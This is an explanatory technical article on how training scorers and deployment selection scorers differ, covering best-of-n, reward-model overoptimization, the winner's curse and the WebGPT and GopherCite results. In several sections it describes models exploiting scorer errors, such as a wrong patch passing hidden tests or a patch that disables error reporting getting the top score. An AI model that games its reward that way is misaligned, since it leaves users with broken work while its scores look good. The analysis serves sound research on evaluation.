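# When one scorer trains a model and another picks its outputs

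## What a scorer does in training and at deployment

To answer a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. A developer who sends the same prompt sixteen times therefore usually gets sixteen different answers, called samples. Some samples are better than others, and developers tell them apart with a scorer, which is any automatic procedure that gives an output a score.

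In training, the training scorer gives each output a score that serves as the reward, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. At deployment, when people use the finished model, the system can draw several samples for one request and return only the one that the selection scorer rates highest. One program can do both jobs, but often two different programs do them.

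A company might train a coding assistant to repair bugs by running each proposed patch against tests the model cannot see and rewarding the patches that pass. These hidden tests are the training scorer. A customer's bug comes with no hidden tests, so in the product the assistant writes sixteen patches, and a separate model trained to estimate whether a patch is right picks the one the customer gets. That model is the selection scorer. To find out whether the product works, the company needs an outside evaluator, which is a person, exact check or separate scorer that measures the result but has no part in training or selection. This could be an engineer who reads the patches or a fresh set of tests.

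### Reward models, verifiers and judges

A reward model learns from preferences. People, or another AI system, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual statistical recipe, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

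If one patch scores 2 and another scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring patch 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. Adding 100 to the score of every patch for a given bug would leave all the predictions unchanged.

A verifier checks whether an output is correct. It can be a trained model or an ordinary program that runs tests or compares a final answer with a known one. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. The categories overlap, since a language model that checks whether a proof is valid is both a verifier and a judge.

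### Training against a score

The model in training is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy produces outputs, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that the better-rated outputs become more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the goal as

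maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the score, π the policy and π_ref the original model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π/π_ref). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the policy has not moved. The constant β sets the price of moving.

The exact solution to this problem multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose 20% of the assistant's patches pass the hidden tests at the start, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. With β = 0.5, each passing patch gains a factor of about 7.4 over each failing one, which raises the pass rate to 65% and moves the policy 0.47 nats from where it started. Halving β raises the pass rate to 93% and the distance to 1.27 nats. A wrong patch that passes the tests gains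 the same factor as a right one.

The penalty limits how far such errors can carry the policy, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct them. The result can be overoptimization, in which the scorer's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model improves on new examples too, but the measure is wrong. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are unhelpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because the reward model happens to favour them.

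### Best-of-n

The standard way to select at deployment is best-of-n: draw n outputs and return the one that the selection scorer rates highest. The model's parameters stay as they were. The distribution of what users receive changes all the same, and one can measure that change in nats too. The usual formula is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence can be derived from ranks. Each patch the assistant might write has a percentile u, from 0 for the one the scorer rates worst to 1 for the one it rates best. The percentile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and for the highest of n draws E[log u] equals −1/n. With n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Increasing the divergence further soon takes many more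 samples, since 64 samples give 3.2 nats and a thousand give only 5.9.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers used as if it were exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the model rarely repeats an output in n tries, and it can be far off otherwise. For a model with just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overestimates the divergence when the scorer gives only a few distinct grades. If a pass/fail check picks among sixteen patches, each with a 20% chance of passing, the chosen patch passes 97% of the time and the true divergence is 1.44 nats, well under the formula's 1.8.

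Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output beats a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. That comparison uses the selection scorer's own scores, so the 94% doesn't measure what an engineer would think of the patch.

Reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further in KL than best-of-n does, according to Lambert. Best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates' scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which one it picks. The penalized training objective also depends on the size of the scores, and doubling them has the same effect as halving β. If a scorer ranks patches well but its scores are badly proportioned, this will affect training but not selection.

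### Why the two scorers come to differ

A developer can use the same scorer to train a model and to pick its outputs. *CellFluxRL* (2026) does this with a model that generates images of cells after a drug or other intervention, using one set of reward functions both to train the model and to pick the best of its N images. This works because everything those functions need is available at deployment.

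The hidden tests are unavailable for the coding assistant. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that keep learning while in use. Without a trusted verifier, its method runs the candidate programs on a shared set of inputs and gives higher scores to those that behave like the others. In mathematics, the usual substitute for a verifier is a vote among final answers. Agreement is some evidence of correctness, but sixteen patches from one model can easily contain the same mistake.

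Another reason is that a verifier available at deployment may be too slow or expensive to run on every sample. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) study systems in which a less expensive reward model ranks the candidates and the verifier checks only those at the top. Their algorithm decides for each prompt when to draw more samples and when to run the verifier. On problems where at least one sampled candidate was correct, it always found a correct one, at a mean cost 2.9 times lower in mathematics and 5.5 times lower in programming than the least expensive fixed scheme with the same success rate. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that a candidate with a higher reward-model score is at least as likely to pass the verifier. Dughmi and colleagues checked this assumption on their benchmarks, and proved that without some such link between the two scorers, any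 method can incur a far higher cost than necessary. The selector in *HSRM* (2026) reduces the cost of scoring further by using internal states that the generator already computed while writing, instead of rereading the candidate's text.

Scorers also change over time. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, using a second model as the verifier. They retrained the verifier between rounds because flaws in the proofs become harder to spot as the prover improves. Similarly, when a company repairs its scorer after release, the policy still has whatever it learned from the old one.

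Sometimes the selector comes from a different organization than the model. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a critic model that the makers of a coding agent trained to choose among patches, without changing the underlying language model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems graded by hidden tests, the success rate rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical verifier meant to work with any generator, including those its makers did not help train.

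### Three kinds of difference

In the simplest case, training and deployment use different scorers, with hidden tests in training and a learned estimator at deployment. The important measure is then transfer, which is how much of a gain under the optimized scorer also appears under another. High transfer isn't necessarily good, because two scorers can agree by giving high scores to good patches or to the same bad ones. The mistakes they have in common are their shared error, which determines how errors add up when one scorer trains the model and the other selects its outputs.

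A scorer can also stay the same but face outputs it was not built for. A reward model learns from a fixed collection of comparisons, but training changes the policy until its outputs no longer resemble that collection. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that this makes errors more likely just as training pushes the policy toward them. In the example, an estimator trained on last year's clumsy patches may be a poor guide to this year's polished ones. *V1* (2026) proposes training a single model as both generator and verifier, so that the verifier is always trained on current outputs.

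Finally, the scorer and the outputs can both be familiar from training while the procedure around them changes. For example, an erratic assistant might repair any bug with probability one half on each attempt, while a rigid assistant always repairs the easy half of the bugs and never the hard half. Training that scores single patches gives both an average reward of 0.5. If the hidden tests then choose among sixteen patches per bug, the erratic assistant repairs almost every bug and the rigid one still repairs half. The training reward did not reflect this large difference in value, even though it came from the same tests. Developers can change the reward to account for selection, but many training runs score one output at a time.

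In 2023, Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* gave a more general explanation for such gaps. It argued that the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation are "numerically decoupled": developers optimize or design each one separately, then assume that progress in one means progress in the others. A reward model learns to predict human preferences, and in practice it often agrees with at most 60 to 75% of held-out ones. The policy learns to raise the reward model's score. Evaluation uses benchmarks, human raters or judges that may have little to do with either objective. Lambert and Calandra call this problem objective mismatch, a term from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which a system learns to predict its surroundings accurately but needs predictions that are useful for control. Their position paper shows that the assumed correlation is unproven, but doesn't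 show how often it fails. A selection scorer adds a fourth part to their scheme, with its own objective.

### What developers disclose

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a verifier on experts' grades of 0, 0.5 or 1 and used its grades to reward a proof-writing model. The reward also gave a weight of 0.24 to how well the model assessed its own proof, based on whether its grade matched the verifier's and whether the flaws it listed were real. For the hardest problems at test time, the final proof-writing model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, kept the proofs with the best average grades and refined them for up to sixteen rounds.

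So the selection scorer was a separate model from the training verifier, but it started from the verifier's parameters and was rewarded for agreeing with it, which makes shared errors likely. Human experts independently graded the top proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition at 118 points out of 120, which is strong evidence that selection worked there. Other results in the paper are weaker evidence because the final verifier did the grading. When it scores the model's own choice among 32 attempts above the average attempt, that shows agreement between two closely related scorers.

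Anthropic discloses less. Its September 2025 announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reports 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified for single attempts and 82.0% for a "high compute" procedure. The procedure samples several patches in parallel, discards those that break the tests visible in the repository, and uses "an internal scoring model" to pick from the rest. Anthropic does not say there how it trained the scoring model, or whether the same model or data also shaped Claude's reward. Readers also can't tell how much of the 4.8-point gain came from the scoring model and how much from discarding broken patches.

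In December 2025 the coding tool Cursor added a judge for users who run several agents on one task. The judge compares the finished solutions, recommends one and explains the choice. A staff member wrote on the company's forum that the judge examines the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solution is correct, but does not specifically optimize for code size, style or cost. Cursor did not say in the thread which model does the judging. One user in the thread was running Cursor's own model alongside Grok Code, which comes from another company. Cursor's judge selects among outputs from such models even though Cursor did not set their training reward.

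A system that runs several attempts in parallel does not necessarily use a scorer to pick among them. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card mentions a ChatGPT setting that uses parallel test-time compute, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement describes a mode that explores several hypotheses at once. Both descriptions would also fit a system that merges its attempts or takes a vote. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) is more specific about a programming contest. The system selected which programs to submit using public tests, tests written by the model and a learned scoring function, and it scored nearly 60 points more than the 156 that random submission would have earned. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported that the newer o3 model reached gold-medal level without hand-built selection of this kind, so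 a selection step disclosed for one model may not be used in the next.

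## A worked example with two imperfect scorers

A small model with invented numbers shows how a gain under one scorer appears under another. Call the training scorer A, the selection scorer B and the true quality of a patch Q. Each scorer reports the quality plus two errors:

A = Q + S + E_A
B = Q + S + E_B

S is the shared error. For example, both scorers might overrate patches that work on ordinary inputs but crash on unusual ones. E_A and E_B are private errors. For example, B might overrate patches with tidy comments, which don't affect A's score. All four quantities are independent, normally distributed and zero on average over the patches the original model writes for a bug. Q has variance 1, so one unit is one standard deviation of quality. S, E_A and E_B each have variance 0.5, so each scorer's scores have variance 2.

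With these numbers, each scorer picks the better of two random patches 75% of the time, which is the top of Lambert and Calandra's range for real reward models. A and B agree with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than either is right.

### Selection without training

Let B choose the best of sixteen patches from the original model. The highest of sixteen draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. B's scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning patch has an average B-score of 2.50.

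The other figures follow by regression on B. For normal quantities like these, the average of any X among patches with B-score b is

E[X | B = b] = b · Cov(X, B) / Var(B).

Quality has covariance 1 with B, whose variance is 2, so true quality rises by half of the 2.50 rise in B-score, or 1.25. The shared error and B's private error each rise by a quarter of it, about 0.62. A shares Q and S with B, which gives the two scorers a covariance of 1.5, so the average A-score rises by 1.87. An outside evaluator with unrelated errors would measure the true gain of 1.25. Checking B's choice with A therefore removes only half of the exaggeration.

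Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same rule for a scorer that equals true quality plus independent normal noise. The true gain is the scorer's gain times the fraction Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(error)), which is one half here. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate this fraction to the scorer's accuracy in pairwise comparisons. The fraction is one half at 75% accuracy but only about a tenth at 60%.

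Under this rule, true quality always rises as the selected score rises. The best of a thousand patches would gain 2.29. But Gao and colleagues saw true scores eventually fall in their experiments, and concluded that real scorers must violate at least one of the assumptions.

### The winner's curse

B overstates the quality of the chosen patch by 1.25, even though its errors average zero over all patches, because picking the highest score favours patches that B overrates. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value tends to overpay. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-n.

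Smith and Winkler studied this effect in business decisions in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). In one of their examples, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates the values of three options, each worth exactly zero, with a standard normal error on each estimate. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. They propose shrinking the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the patch model, this means halving every B-score, which turns 2.50 into the correct 1.25.

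Halving the scores keeps them in the same order, so the correction improves the forecast but doesn't change which patch is chosen. The curse differs from overoptimization because the chosen patch really is 1.25 better than average.

### Training on A, then selecting

With β = 1, ideal training on A multiplies each patch's original probability by e^A. The original density of A is proportional to e^(−a²/4), and multiplying it by e^a gives a curve proportional to e^(−(a−2)²/4). The mean of A moves from 0 to 2, and its variance stays at 2. The KL divergence is therefore 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 nat.

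Regression on A then gives a rise of 1 in Q, 0.5 in the shared error and 0.5 in A's private error. B's private error doesn't change. The average B-score therefore rises by 1.5, of which 1 is quality and 0.5 is shared error.

Training has shifted the averages but not the variances or covariances. Selecting the best of sixteen patches from the trained model therefore adds as much as it did before training, and the two selectors do equally well.

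| Procedure | A-score | B-score | Unrelated evaluator | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, B picks from 16 | +1.87 | +2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Trained on A, single sample | +2.00 | +1.50 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Trained on A, A picks from 16 | +4.50 | +3.37 | +2.25 | +2.25 |
| Trained on A, B picks from 16 | +3.87 | +4.00 | +2.25 | +2.25 |

In this model, a difference between scorers does no harm by itself. A developer comparing the last two systems by A-score would prefer the one that uses A twice, and a developer comparing them by B-score would prefer the other, but users get patches of the same quality from both. The shared error accumulates to 1.12 in both systems because both scorers reward it.

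Some evidence suggests that the normal model is a reasonable starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, a policy that has moved K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). With a perfect scorer, a policy could gain 1.41 units from one nat, and A's errors reduce this to 1. A second limit replaces K with log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

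To test the second limit, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, which stood in for the truth. The best true gain grew roughly as √(log M), both for best-of-n and for the exponential reweighting used above. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy, and real training can break the model's assumptions.

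### Training can leave A with nothing to rank

Suppose A has a maximum score, as a set of hidden tests does, and training continues until every patch reaches it. All sixteen samples then get the same score from A, so picking by A is no better than picking at random.

How much B adds depends on what training did to the patches. If they still vary as much as before and A has a ceiling, B adds its usual 1.25. Training might instead have given every patch the same underlying total Q + S + E_A, which removes much of the variation B selects on. With that total fixed, the covariance of Q with B falls from 1 to 0.25 and B's variance falls from 2 to 0.875, so picking the best of sixteen by B adds only 0.47.

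Dorner and colleagues provide an exact treatment for answers that are simply right or wrong. A verifier with a cutoff accepts some share of the right answers and some share of the wrong ones. The verifier's ROC curve plots the first share against the second as the cutoff varies. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this curve and the generator's initial success rate π fully determine the accuracy of best-of-n on a given question. As n grows, accuracy approaches

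πs / (πs + 1 − π),

where s is the slope of the curve at its strictest end. It measures how many times more readily the verifier gives its highest scores to a right answer than to a wrong one. If even the strictest cutoff accepts some right answers and no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose an assistant fixes a bug 20% of the time, and a checker approves 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. The slope is 90/10 = 9, so accuracy approaches 69% as the number of samples grows. It reaches that level by 16 samples, and drawing more does not raise it.

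Training on the checker gives the same result. Dorner and colleagues show that as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal policy for a pass/fail reward becomes the original model restricted to outputs that pass. That policy is right 69% of the time, and selecting with the same checker afterwards adds nothing. The checker has raised the odds of a correct answer from 1:4 to 9:4. A second checker with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would multiply the odds by nine again, to 81:4, or 95%. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, accuracy would stay at 69%. Selecting with a different scorer therefore helps here, provided that its errors are different too.

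Accuracy with only a few samples can't be used to predict the limit it approaches as more are drawn. With two samples, accuracy depends only on π and the total area under the ROC curve, while the limit depends on the end of the curve where the threshold is strictest. Dorner and colleagues compared several verifiers on sampled solutions to a single school mathematics problem. The verifiers' accuracies were almost the same up to three samples and then diverged.

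### B can become unreliable on trained outputs

B may have learned from patches unlike those the trained model writes. If the variance of its private error rises from 0.5 to 4 on that model's patches and nothing else changes, B's total variance becomes 5.5 and its standard deviation 2.35. Picking the best of sixteen then adds 1.77/2.35, or 0.75, instead of 1.25.

B's score for the winner rises by 4.14 instead of 2.50. The less reliable scorer shows the larger improvement because noise spreads its scores out, which makes the highest score higher. In this situation A would be the better selector.

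In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a related decline in mathematics. They used verifiers to discard weak partial solutions during a search, and compared how often the search produced at least one correct solution with how often plain repeated sampling did. With 32 solutions per problem and a verifier that estimates the chance of eventual success, the search was 19 percentage points behind on problems of difficulty level 4. The gap was 26 points when training had left out that level. On level 5, it widened from 24 to 33 points.

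For a verifier that grades individual steps, the gap widened by only one or two points. These experiments tested verifiers on new problems, which the generator hadn't trained on either. The results show that a verifier can get worse outside its training data, but not how much worse it gets when the policy changes.

### B's score can run against quality

A more serious failure occurs if higher B-scores go with lower quality among the trained patches. If B-score and true quality have a covariance of −0.2 and B has a standard deviation of 1, picking the patch with the highest B-score out of sixteen lowers true quality by 0.35. The loss grows with more samples, reaching 0.65 with a thousand.

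This can happen to a scorer that works well on the original model's patches. Suppose B weights the shared error three times as heavily as A does, so that B = Q + 3S + E_B. On the original patches, picking the best of sixteen by B still raises quality by 0.72. Now suppose training brings every patch to the same underlying A-score. Patches with more of the shared error then tend to have less real quality, because both count toward the same total. B weights the error so heavily that it now tends to give the worse patches higher scores, and picking the best of sixteen by B lowers quality by 0.26.

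Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns that can appear as n grows. True quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The normal model gives the first pattern, and a negative covariance gives the last. Average quality changes direction at most once as n grows if true quality changes direction at most once between the lowest score and the highest. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem without that condition, claiming at most one change for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose a patch's true quality is 22u − 40u² + 21u³, where u is its percentile by B-score, from 0 to 1. Average quality is then 2.92 for one sample, 3.07 for the best of two and 2.82 for the best of ten, and it climbs back toward 3 as n increases further, so it changes direction twice.

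In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made true quality fall as the score rose, but only among the highest-scoring responses. Their remedy was to pick a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. Even when only the top 5% of scores were misleading, a well-tuned version gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with around fifty or more samples. The tuning requires outputs with known true scores.

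### Rare mistakes and missing good outputs

A scorer can be accurate on nearly every patch and still often pick a bad one when it chooses from many samples. Suppose one patch in a thousand switches off the code that reports errors, and B gives every such patch the highest possible score. B will then pick one 1.6% of the time when it chooses from sixteen samples, and 63% of the time when it chooses from a thousand.

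Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general bound that covers this case. It limits how far best-of-n falls short of a chosen comparison policy, up to constant factors:

shortfall ≲ R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

R is the largest possible reward, and ε² is the scorer's mean squared error over the original model's outputs. C measures how rare the comparison policy's outputs are under the original model. For example, one kind of patch might make up 5% of the original model's outputs. If the comparison policy writes only those patches, in the same relative proportions, C is 1/0.05, or 20.

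The second term grows with n because best-of-n can make any output up to n times more likely. If the scorer's mistakes fall on exactly the outputs that gain most, the mean squared error among selected outputs can be n times the original. In the normal model, the term would allow an average error of 4 with sixteen samples, but B overstates quality by only 1.25. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases, with the errors placed on rare outputs, in which the loss does grow at the rate of the second term, apart from logarithmic factors. They propose a different selection rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour any output, however many samples the system draws, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as n increases.

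The first term of the bound concerns outputs that the model seldom writes. Suppose B is good at recognising patches that fix the underlying cause of a bug, and the original model writes such a patch 5% of the time. The chance that sixteen samples contain at least one is 56%. If training on A favours quick fixes and cuts the rate to 0.25%, that chance drops to 4%, and C rises from 20 to 400.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that a sampling method's shortfall depends on both the generator's coverage of good answers and the verifier's ROC curve. Improving B would do little for the trained assistant, because in 96% of cases its sixteen samples contain no patch of the kind B recognises well. The developer would have to draw far more samples or change the training so that the model keeps writing such patches.

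## WebGPT used one reward model for both jobs

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI connected the language model GPT-3 to a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They built one reward model and used it both to provide the reward in reinforcement learning and to select answers in best-of-n. People then judged each method alone and the two together. Because both methods used the same scorer, disagreement between scorers can't explain any disappointing result from combining them, so WebGPT serves as the comparison for the later cases.

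### The system and its data

The model receives the question and the current web page as text and outputs a command, such as a search, click or scroll. It can also quote a passage as a reference. When browsing ends, it writes an answer from the references. Best-of-64 runs the whole process, including browsing, 64 times.

GPT-3 first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People then compared pairs of model answers, giving most weight to whether the references supported the claims. About 16,000 comparisons trained the reward model, and another 5,500 were used only for evaluation. Labellers agreed 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning started from the imitation model, with a penalty for KL divergence from it.

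Imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning each used a separate set of questions, so the policy could not exploit anything the reward model may have memorised about which answers people liked on its own training questions. This separation does not protect against errors that apply to every question. For example, Nakano and colleagues warn that their comparisons favour references that labellers find convincing, even when the references give a one-sided picture.

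### Selection did better than training

Human raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest imitation model (175 billion parameters) to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred single answers from the reinforcement-learned model over the same baseline 58% of the time. These rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so selection gained more than twice as much. Selection also moved the output distribution less, by 3.2 nats by the usual formula for 64 samples, compared with about 12 nats for reinforcement learning when it stopped.

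Picking from the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning was hardly better than picking from the imitation model's. Nakano and colleagues therefore left reinforcement learning out of their final systems, which used best-of-4, best-of-16 or best-of-64 depending on model size. Raters preferred the largest system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

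The 58% reflects a strong baseline, because careful tuning of the imitation model had closed much of the initial gap between it and the reinforcement-learned model. Reinforcement learning has many more settings to tune than best-of-n, which has almost none. Best-of-64 takes 64 times as much compute per question.

Selection had an advantage partly because WebGPT visits many more websites in sixty-four attempts than in one, and the reward model scores each attempt with what was found as part of its input. This part of the advantage was unrelated to errors in the reward model. OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same reason.

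### Which problems a different selection scorer would cure

Nakano and colleagues suggest that the combination added little because both steps optimized the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize. In the worked example, using a scorer twice did no harm by itself. It does harm when the scores no longer track quality among the trained model's outputs, for instance because most answers already have the features the scorer overrates, or because nearly all of them get its maximum score. A selection scorer with different mistakes would help in those cases.

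The WebGPT paper also suggests that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the samples. Using a different scorer for selection can't fix this, because choosing among 64 nearly identical answers gains little even with a perfect scorer.

Another problem is that the reward model was trained mainly on comparisons of answers from imitation models and best-of-n, which may have made it more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning. A second reward model would probably have the same weakness unless its training data included answers from the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

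Nakano and colleagues offered these as possible reasons and did not test them separately. One test would be to use a second reward model to choose among answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. They had a suitable reward model but used it only for measurement.

### The validation reward model

This second model, also with 175 billion parameters, learned from a separate part of the comparison data. For each question, the training reward model picked the best of n answers, and the validation reward model scored that answer.

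Repeating this many times for every n would waste samples, so Nakano and colleagues drew N answers once, sorted them by training score and worked out how often each would win. The answer in position i, counting from the worst, is the best of a random n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the validation scores by these probabilities gives the expected result of best-of-n.

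The estimates matched human preferences well for best-of-n up to 64 samples. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic for large enough n, because the validation model would eventually be overoptimized as well. They also limited their claim to outputs that had not gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model. Using separate data gives the two reward models some different errors, but both were trained on the same labellers' judgments of similar answers, so a policy that exploits an error they share will score well on both.

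### Gao and colleagues' curves

It was too expensive to collect enough human judgements to trace how quality changes throughout optimization. Gao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on WebGPT, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the policy's score under the gold model.

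They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with separately fitted values of α and β for each method. For best-of-n, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start. For reinforcement learning it is the gain at d = 1, since that formula has an infinite slope at zero and probably doesn't hold there. In both, β sets how fast the gain per unit of distance shrinks.

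Gao and colleagues link α to ordinary noise in the proxy, which reduces every gain by a fixed share. They link β mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The normal model in the previous section includes only the noise. In that model, ideal training on A raised true quality by exactly d, which corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly depended on proxy size.

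The gold-score gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and reaches zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

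Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They also report similar-looking curves in WebGPT's environment.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. For the same proxy score, reinforcement learning raised the gold score less at first but reached a higher peak. Selection therefore doesn't always win as it did in WebGPT, and these experiments had no browser, which could favour selection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that distance is a poor way to compare methods because a policy can move far in directions where the scorer is accurate, or move slightly and reach outputs that it scores wrongly.

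The KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off between distance and gold score in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. Their formula suggests that collecting fresh comparisons would help more. If developers retrain the reward model k times during a run, and α and β stay constant, the final gain rises by βd·log k. Fresh comparisons would address the gap in WebGPT's comparison data, but not the noise that α reflects.

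A gold reward model makes mistakes too. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But the best of 30,000, an answer about a pothole, got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, and they don't include that model's own errors.

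### Selection after reinforcement learning in later systems

DeepMind came close to repeating WebGPT's comparison within months. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with quotations. Human raters judged whether each answer was both plausible and supported by its quotation.

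| Procedure | Short factual questions | "Explain Like I'm Five" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, single answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement-learned model, single answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement-learned model, best of 64 (left) or 16 (right) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The combination did worse than selection alone on factual questions, but it did better on questions from WebGPT's own source, even though it used a quarter as many samples. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, and each percentage has a 90% margin of error of six to eight points. The results count against a rule that selection adds nothing after reinforcement learning with a reward model, but they don't settle whether the combination is better than selection alone.

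DeepMind used the same reward models to train its chat model Sparrow and to select its answers, but combined their scores differently (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). One model predicted which answer people prefer, and another predicted whether an answer breaks a rule. In training, the two scores were put on a common scale and added. In selection, they were multiplied, using a geometric mean over the rules. If the estimated chance that an answer follows some rule is almost zero, the product is almost zero too, whereas in a sum a high preference score can make up for it. Training and selection can therefore favour different answers even with the same reward models.

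More recent experiments support the explanation about variety. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) used one reward model to train the model, select outputs and measure success, so the reward model's errors could not affect the comparison. The trained model's lead over the original still shrank as the number of samples grew, and its outputs became more alike during training. In the normal model, where training shifts the average but does not change the spread, the lead would have stayed constant.

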